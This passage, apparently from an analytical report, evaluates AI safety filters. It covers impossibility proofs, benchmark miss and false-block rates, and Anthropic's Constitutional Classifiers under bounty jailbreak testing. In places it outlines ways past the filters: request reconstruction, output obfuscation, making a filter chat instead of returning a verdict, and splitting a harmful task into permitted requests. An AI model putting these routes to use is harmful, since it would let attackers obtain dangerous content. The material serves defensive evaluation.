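The researchers draw much broader conclusions, arguing in the 2025 version that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and in the 2026 version that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorems don't support a general rule about spending, because they show that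 filters much weaker than the model can fail, but not that equally strong ones would succeed.

Ball and colleagues defend their artificial model by pointing to flaws that looked equally artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, an attacker used one such flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency, to steal more than $60 million. The 2026 version of their paper also reports that other researchers, inspired by the theory, got forbidden replies from several commercial chatbots. The gap in computing power is therefore also a practical weakness, though the evidence for this comes from experiments and not from the theorem.

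The worst case matters most to someone who wants a guarantee without trusting the model's provider. If a storefront certified a filter as safe with any model a studio might connect to it, the theorem would count directly against that certificate. Tests could support a certificate that covers only one filter with one known model.

### The claim that no guardrail is robust

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. According to the announcement, some prompt will always get past an AI system's rules.

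That conclusion needs a further condition to be true, because a filter that blocks every message is a finite rule that nobody can get past. In the proof, the statement that the guardrails cannot prove is that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a given length, which is a fact about how far the prompt can be compressed. A filter can recognise a prompt as forbidden without knowing how compressible it is, so the proof does not show that any forbidden prompt gets through. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement that is supposed to be true but unprovable is false.

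Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim, in his words, is a state "where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

### Raising the cost of an attack

This aim is also the best reply to the impossibility results. They concern the worst case, so a filter that can be evaded in principle may still stop most attackers. None of them establishes how often attacks happen, how many hours or dollars a successful one takes, or whether the model's answer is still useful afterwards.

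*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a calculation. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get and how long it takes. The developer adds time for obstacles such as account bans, which make retrying harder. It then compares the total with an estimate of how long people who intend harm would keep trying, and works out how much the product adds to the risk that would exist without it.

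Suppose 1,000 people a year want some forbidden information from a model. 900 would give up within an hour, 95 within a week, and 5 would continue for months. If the guardrails raise the time needed from ten minutes to two weeks, they stop all but the last five, even though a successful attack exists. A worst-case theorem could establish only that such an attack exists.

This calculation is vulnerable because attackers can share their work. If one of the five publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying people who report jailbreaks, buying jailbreaks on black markets and updating the guardrails every 24 hours. They also require the developer to estimate how much harm could occur before it could respond if the guardrails suddenly stopped working, and they use a month as a stand-in for the response time.

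Making a filter harder to evade is a less satisfactory answer when a single failure could be disastrous. If the five persistent people want the warlord to swear, the studio can accept that. If they want help with a biological weapon, they are the people the developer most needs to stop, and their persistence suggests that added difficulty would not deter them. Clymer and colleagues limit their example to novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't cover a well-funded group.

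Reducing the number of people who succeed from 1,000 to 5 may still make a disaster far less likely, but it is hard to show that the remaining risk is low enough. In the bound by Amer and colleagues, a very large *λ* has to be offset by a very small *α* × *σ*, and a developer would need an enormous number of tests to demonstrate a probability that small. For these harms the developer needs further protection, such as restricting who can use the model.

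When harm comes from an action, a product can sometimes guarantee that the action won't happen. Amer and colleagues show that a program that observes every action and can stop each one can enforce a ban on specified actions without error. The studio can ensure that the warlord never gives the player his crown, because the game's code can refuse the transfer, but it can't be as sure that he never promises the crown, since he could do so in countless ways.

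For rules about what a text means, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and adversary. The studio might commit to no more than one sexual reply per million conversations with ordinary players, and to guardrails that withstand at least 20 hours of attempts by a skilled tester.

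## How off-the-shelf filters perform on unfamiliar attacks

A studio that wants to know how often a filter will fail usually starts with the test scores that suppliers and researchers publish for off-the-shelf filters, which developers can download or rent. But the players who attack the warlord's game will write messages that appear in no test, and the game has its own rules. The scores help the studio only if they carry over to attacks and rules that are new to the filter.

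### Ten filters and 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely downloadable filters, nearly all from large companies or research institutes. Each filter classified 1,445 prompts from 21 categories and was supposed to block 935 of them and allow the other 510. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, including jailbreaks that people had shared online, harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test, and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and many presented a harmful request as business or academic work.

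| Filter | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 82.8% | 80.8–84.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 81.0% | 78.9–83.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 62.4% | 59.9–64.8% | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 60.7% | 58.2–63.3% | 55.2% | 10.2% |
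| Llama Guard 3-1B (Meta) | 59.9% | 57.4–62.5% | 42.4% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 55.5% | 52.9–58.0% | 50.1% | 34.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 54.7% | 52.2–57.2% | 67.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B (Meta) | 48.4% | 45.9–51.0% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% | 35.5–40.5% | 95.5% | 0.6% |

The confidence intervals show how much each score might vary with another random sample of similar prompts, but not with a different kind of prompt. The intervals of the top two filters overlap, but both filters classified the same prompts, and a paired comparison showed a difference too large to attribute to chance.

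Only the top three filters keep both kinds of error fairly low. Llama Guard 3-8B almost never blocks a harmless prompt, but it lets through more than three quarters of the harmful ones. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and it also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Because that share was 65 per cent, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 65 per cent and beaten seven of the ten filters.

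The same problem affects Young's finding that small filters can outperform larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3-1B scored higher than the 8B version, but it also blocked 36 per cent of harmless prompts, which would make it useless in most games.

Error rates depended heavily on the type of attack. On harmful requests in a business setting, the ten filters together were wrong 97 per cent of the time, and the best of them caught only a quarter of the requests. On the JailbreakBench categories, the error rate was between 9 and 28 per cent.

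### Why accuracy fell on new prompts

Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. Accuracy also fell for the other filters tested, by 6.5 to 46 percentage points. Young suggests test-set contamination as a possible cause. If a filter's training data included the public prompts, the filter may have learned the answers to them instead of learning to recognise harm.

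Part of the fall has a simpler explanation. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, and most filters find harmless prompts easy. The published figures make it possible to estimate how each filter did on harmful prompts alone:

| Filter | Published fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
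| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three leading filters did get much worse, but Llama Guard 3-8B was about equally poor on both groups. Its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different share of harmless prompts.

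Contamination would explain why the filters with the best public scores fell furthest, but Young acknowledges other possible causes. The filters may have adapted to the style of public tests without memorising them, or the new prompts may differ in kind. Some of the labels are also debatable. The study counted it as an error when a filter allowed a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund or a question about how companies detect disinformation campaigns. The annotators agreed closely, but a general safety filter has no rule against late refunds. With only 135 harmful new prompts, a few dozen such cases would change the result considerably. A cleaner test of contamination would compare public prompts with new ones of the same style and difficulty.

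*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An external attack detector had an F1 score of 100 per cent on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 per cent on JailbreakBench, which was published after the detector's release. An F1 score of zero means that the detector caught none of the attacks. Such a total failure may have more to do with what the detector was built to catch than with memorisation. The two studies also treat JailbreakBench differently, one as a familiar public test and the other as an unseen one, because whether a test is new depends on when the supplier trained the filter.

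### Filters that answered the prompt

Two of the ten filters Young tested sometimes answered a prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. An automatic search for long, conversational answers found this in 13.6 per cent of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1 per cent of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's. Some of the answers contained material that the filter should have blocked, such as scripts for manipulating people. Others were harmless, including a mock news article about coffee making people immortal. This probably happens because the suppliers built these filters from general chat models, and some prompts bring back the original behaviour.

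Young warns that a filter could in this way become a source of harmful text. That would happen only if the application showed the filter's response to the user, which a game studio has no reason to do. The missing verdict is a more practical problem. If the studio's code lets a line through unless the filter returns the word "unsafe", a player can bypass the filter by getting it to chat instead of giving a verdict.

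Missing verdicts also make the error rates harder to interpret. The study reports two miss rates for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, 50 per cent and 12.5 per cent, probably because the lower figure leaves out responses without a readable verdict.

### Tests on replies

In all these tests, the filters received only prompts, so the results measure their performance as input filters. Filtering outputs may be easier, because a reply can be openly harmful even when the request was well disguised, or harder, if the attack also disguises the reply.

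The clearest comparison of how filters handle replies uses a test that Roblox built for its own rules. The test contains 2,872 exchanges, 892 of which broke a rule. Nandwana and colleagues ran seven filters and models on it and on five public collections of replies. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Filter or model | Five public reply tests | Roblox's test |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70–87% | 79.6% |
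| GPT-4o, a general model | 68–84% | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 67–85% | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 69–86% | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 58–88% | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 64–86% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54–85% | 3.5% |

The drop recurs on replies, and for some filters it is steeper. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5 per cent, which means it caught only about 2 per cent of the violations. Unfamiliar rules are a more likely cause than memorised answers, because Roblox restricts things that general filters were never trained to flag, such as talk about politicians. Roblox made both the test and the winning filter, which had trained on its own policy. GPT-4o had no such advantage, yet its score fell only slightly, perhaps because a general model is better at applying a policy it has just read.

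Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, found a similar drop on a test that combines 13 public datasets. WildGuard scored 88.9 per cent on its own test and 27.8 per cent on the combined one. On replies alone, it trailed the researchers' filter, GGuard, by 48 points. WildGuard's own data is one of the 13 sources, so the drop must come mainly from the other 12, which include social media posts and judgements about everyday manners. Because all the sources are public, the test can't show how a filter handles new material.

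The same study scored GGuard separately on prompts and replies. It missed 14 per cent of violating prompts but 54 per cent of violating replies. Part of the difference is that GGuard was stricter with prompts, wrongly blocking 32 per cent of acceptable prompts and only 5 per cent of acceptable replies. But it was also worse at distinguishing violating replies from acceptable ones. Given a random violating text and a random acceptable one, GGuard scores the violating one as more dangerous about 84 per cent of the time for prompts and 75 per cent for replies, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. This may be because its training data contained nearly three times as many prompts as replies. A studio that chose GGuard as an output filter based on its prompt scores would greatly underestimate how many violating replies it misses.

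A filter can score fairly well on reply tests while relying little on the replies. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe their own filter, which scores a reply word by word as it streams. The first version averaged 72.8 per cent F1 on six public reply tests. But when the developers tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. It was basing its scores mostly on the prompt. In its training data, 98 per cent of the unsafe replies were harmful from the beginning, so training did little to make it track how a reply develops.

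Lenin and colleagues trained the filter further on 106,000 replies, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the old and new versions. The F1 score rose to 83.6 per cent and wrong flags fell by 38 per cent. For a buyer, it matters more that the public tests had not revealed the original fault. In the warlord's game, a filter with that fault would fail where an output filter is most needed, such as when an innocent question gets a gruesome answer.

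None of these reply tests repeats Young's comparison exactly, because they change the rules or the type of text as well as the wording. They show that filters often do badly outside the material they were built for. It is still unclear how much of the drop in performance would remain if an attacker used new methods against familiar rules.

### False blocks, categories and languages

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four filters on identical items from six public safety tests, half harmful and half harmless. Three of these filters were also among Young's ten, whose harmful prompts were mostly jailbreaks:

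| Filter | Miss rate, general safety tests | Miss rate, mostly jailbreaks | False-block rate, general safety tests | False-block rate, mostly ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 10.9% | 22.0% | 13.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 34.5% | 78.2% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50.2% | 67.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

The miss rates differ by up to 44 points between the studies, while the false-block rates differ by no more than 5. WildGuard is the strictest of the three filters in both studies. A published score may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a filter is strict or lenient, but a poor guide to how many attacks it will miss. Hu notes that WildGuard had trained on data overlapping one of the six tests, so its 10.9 per cent may make it look better than it is.

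ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its rules cover only four types of harm. Even a filter with broader coverage may struggle to handle every category well. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories and concluded that different harms need different boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. They got better results by sending each text to a specialised filter.

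False blocks are also unevenly spread. Machlovi and colleagues found that GGuard's false-block rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for content involving Black or Muslim identities than for content about nonbinary people. A game with a Muslim hero might therefore lose far more harmless lines than the average false-block rate implies. The threshold also made a large difference. At a strict setting, GGuard missed 10 per cent of violating prompts and wrongly blocked 31 per cent of acceptable ones, while at a lenient setting it missed 35 per cent and wrongly blocked 8 per cent.

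There is less evidence on languages other than English. Young, Hu and Machlovi and colleagues tested only English. Lenin and colleagues trained a separate multilingual version of their filter, which scored 83.1 per cent on replies in 17 languages, compared with 78.1 per cent for the best rival. An average over 17 languages can hide a low score in one of them, so a studio releasing a German version needs the German figure.

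A bigger gap is that Young and Hu used single-turn tests, which can't measure the gradual drift that Ramnauth and colleagues describe. These scores don't cover a player who spends an hour leading the warlord towards a forbidden subject.

### Reading published scores as a buyer

Published results are most useful when they come from tests on replies, under rules close to the product's own, with cases written after the supplier trained the filter. Few suppliers offer them. Roblox's test nearly meets these conditions for a platform with Roblox's rules, but a studio with different rules would have to write its own cases.

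A high score on an old public test is weak evidence that a filter will work in a new product. A low score is more informative if the test's rules resemble the product's, because a filter that misses most plainly harmful text in a familiar test is unlikely to do better against a determined attacker. Small differences in rank mean little, because studies can report different scores for the same filter on the same test. *RealGuard* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 score of 45 per cent on SafeRLHF, a public test of replies, while Nandwana and colleagues report 54 per cent. Within *RealGuard*, the filter's scores on five public tests range from 45 to 90 per cent, so a supplier could make it look poor or excellent by choosing the test.

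A buyer should also ask for the miss rate and the false-block rate at the setting the product will use. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 filters, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, using yes-or-no verdicts because many commercial filters return nothing else. A buyer can't tell from verdicts alone whether one filter would still catch more than another if both blocked equally often.

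With both rates, the studio can compare filters by expected cost, as Hu does. Let *v*, *m* and *f* again stand for the share of violations, the miss rate and the false-block rate, and let *k* be the harm of a miss relative to that of a false block. The cost per text is

(1 − *v*)*f* + *vkm*.

By Hu's figures, if 1 text in 100 violates the rules, WildGuard is a better choice than Llama Guard 3 only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false block. If 1 in 10,000 does, a miss has to be about 3,500 times as bad. Sexual content in a children's game might be that bad, but a warlord character admitting to being a computer program hardly is. The studio would still need to replace the miss rates used here with its own, because both filters' miss rates were two to three times as high on jailbreaks.

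## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under sustained testing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed results on how filters hold up against people who keep changing their attack. It has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, as it calls its filters, and has redesigned them when attacks worked. The filters originally covered one narrow domain, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also controls both the model and the filter, so it works under much better conditions than the warlord's studio does.

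### Training from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example requests and replies for each kind of content, and Anthropic varied these by translating them and rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's message and one to check the model's reply. To reduce false blocks, it also trained them on harmless requests from a contractor.

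Roblox built its filter in much the same way, by turning a policy document into machine-written examples. When a rule changes or a new attack appears, developers using this method can edit the document and generate new examples without waiting for people to label real conversations.

Anthropic's early results, including the better-known figures, come from two different versions of the system. The first was a prototype. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

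Anthropic then built a more lenient version that needed less computation and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. Without the classifiers, 86 per cent of the attacks worked, and with them 4.4 per cent did. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of attacks were carried out on the earlier, impractical prototype, not on this version.

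In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by its Constitutional Classifiers to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had passed all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge.

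Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in a live service. Its safeguards plan for live models includes more powerful classifiers that check conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. These are fair points, but a group that badly wants the information could keep trying for longer than a week.

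### Checking the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the separate classifiers. A reconstruction attack scatters a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text and relies on the model to reassemble it. An output obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the request. In those cases, a classifier that receives only the reply cannot recognise it as harmful. Glukhov and colleagues had assumed this kind of filter in their argument about reversible rewriting, in which a sentence about the moon can stand for a forbidden one.

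The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first checks the user's message. As the model writes its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of text together with the message and the reply so far, and a high enough score stops the reply. The system stores earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The researchers did not need a new training method because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the reply.

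Anthropic compared separate classifiers with an exchange classifier in another bounty programme, where participants looked for one method that would work on eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer, and an attack was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

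The rate fell by more than half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million attempts, but the counts are small. Suppose the two designs were equally hard to break. Each of the 15 finds would then have a probability of 226/(695 + 226), or 0.245, of being an attack on the exchange classifier, and the average split would be about 11 to 4. The probability that the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer is

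0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245^2 × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.16 ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The calculation also treats the discoveries as independent, so it overstates the evidence if one skilled participant found several related attacks.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come entirely from the added context. The exchange classifier was also a larger and more capable model than the old output classifier. The two systems guarded different Claude models too, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

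The exchange classifier also took longer to defeat than the separate classifiers. Four attacks worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing power than the pair it replaced. Since most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes roughly 10 per cent of them to the larger one, which makes the final decision.

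A false alarm from the small classifier uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the researchers could set its threshold low. A cascade's weakness is that an attack the small classifier misses never reaches the large one. If the small classifier flags 98 per cent of attacks and the large one catches 95 per cent of those, the system catches about 93 per cent of all attacks.

With newer classifiers and better engineering, the cascade used less than a fifth of the computation that the exchange classifier did. Participants found 5 high-risk attacks in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions.

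The cascade yielded no universal jailbreak in more than half a million bounty attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, however, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended on who was testing and what tools they used, as well as on the quality of the filter, and buyers should find it less reassuring.

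### Probes on the model's activations

The small classifier still accounted for about 77 per cent of the cascade's cost because it had to process all the traffic. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

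*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*, and *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *z* the score. The second formula turns the score into *p*, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so during training the researchers average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose one token scores 6 and the other 15 score −2. Alone, the 6 would mean a 99.8 per cent probability of harm, but the average is −1.5, which means a probability of about 18 per cent. In operation, the probe uses a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because the system then stores only one number between tokens.

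The training examples pose another problem, because their labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless sentences and differ only at the end, where one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate for the shared beginning. The researchers therefore weight each token's error in proportion to

*e*^(*s*/*τ*),

where *s* is the averaged score and *τ* is a setting that they fixed at 1. A token with an averaged score of 2 gets about 148 times the weight of one at −3. Training then concentrates on the passages that look dangerous, and the probe can give the harmless beginning a low score without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in an innocent exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop the rest of a reply.

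The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. It did almost as well as the larger classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. On these attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm.

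Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that a model's activations will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but recorded attacks can't confirm it, because the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe that reads those activations.

A developer needs access to a model's activations to install a probe. The warlord's studio rents its model and receives only the text, so neither the studio nor its filter supplier could add one. The storefront could not require them to add one unless the model's provider cooperated.

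### Results for the final system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the verdict depends on a combined score that weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The researchers ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, which would have been refused if the verdicts had been enforced.

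Participants in the bounty programme then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions.

| Design | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Live requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
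| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 in the bounty programme | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth of that used by the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing power required.

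The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent comes from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073 per cent of requests on live traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly fewer requests than the final system does.

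One find is too few to establish that the final system is harder to break than the cascade. The evidence that checking the whole exchange helps is stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the designs were equally hard to break, a split this uneven in their favour would occur about 4.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also made the later searches easier by giving participants sample questions and grading criteria, which should have increased the number of finds.

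The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. In the last round, participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which means that many must have been quick variations on one another. A participant who sends a thousand near-identical messages lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt without testing the filter much.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on a strict cut-off. In their results, the researchers count only attacks that work on all eight questions, but elsewhere they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority. The single attack on the final system worked on at least six questions, so it would probably count as universal under the looser definition.

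A flag rate of 0.05 per cent would stop about 10,000 of the warlord's 20 million monthly replies. The studio couldn't expect a rate that low, though, because the warlord talks about violence constantly, while few people ask Claude about weapons of mass destruction.

### What a jailbreak does to the answer

Disguising a request and its answer can make the model less capable. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, under the conditions of two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other.

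Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The first attack therefore removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The loss matters most when a task requires many correct steps. If an attacker needed five correct answers, and each was as likely to be right as an answer on the test, the chance of getting all five would fall from about 22 per cent to 0.4 per cent with the first attack and 3 per cent with the second. A novice may also be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

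This protection is real but unreliable. The gap between the two attacks suggests to the researchers that someone could find another that does less damage. It also protects against only some harms. A player who wants the warlord to use a slur doesn't need him to reason about science, and the insult still works if it is clumsy or partly garbled.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with classifiers for a much wider range of subjects: cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. This fallback is less annoying than a refusal when a request is wrongly flagged, and it allowed Anthropic to set the classifiers strictly. The company reports that they intervened in less than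 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05 per cent.

Tests before Fable 5's release were encouraging but found some weaknesses. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. In tests made up mostly of simple tasks, Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it, succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Soon after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

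Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a different finding led to the model's suspension. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Any product built on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks, however good the product's own guardrails were.

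Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and the company considers an attack that gets past only this margin much less serious than one that obtains dangerous help. It also found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them very strong.

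Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with other companies. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably get that rating. The scale makes sense for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't fit the warlord's game, because a parent would object to sexual text in a children's game even though players could get it from many other programs.

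For the relaunch, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this figure. It covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

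### Later versions

Anthropic soon began to relax the strictest rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but the company reports no miss rate, so a buyer cannot tell whether the filter became easier to evade.

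Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same combination of a probe and a larger classifier for cybersecurity. The classifier, trained partly on attacks from automated testers, caught nearly every harmful example in a fixed test. Against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls and retry after each block, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 had. Anthropic reports no sign of a jailbreak in the most severe category, but it doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

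The same document gives an example of the mosaic problem. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 produced no complete attack by itself. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the overall aim, but in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that were each permitted. In four of those sessions, they obtained a working attack with help from a weaker model.

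Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could already do. Testing this expectation would require running the weaker models alone on the same tasks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these results describe an earlier version.

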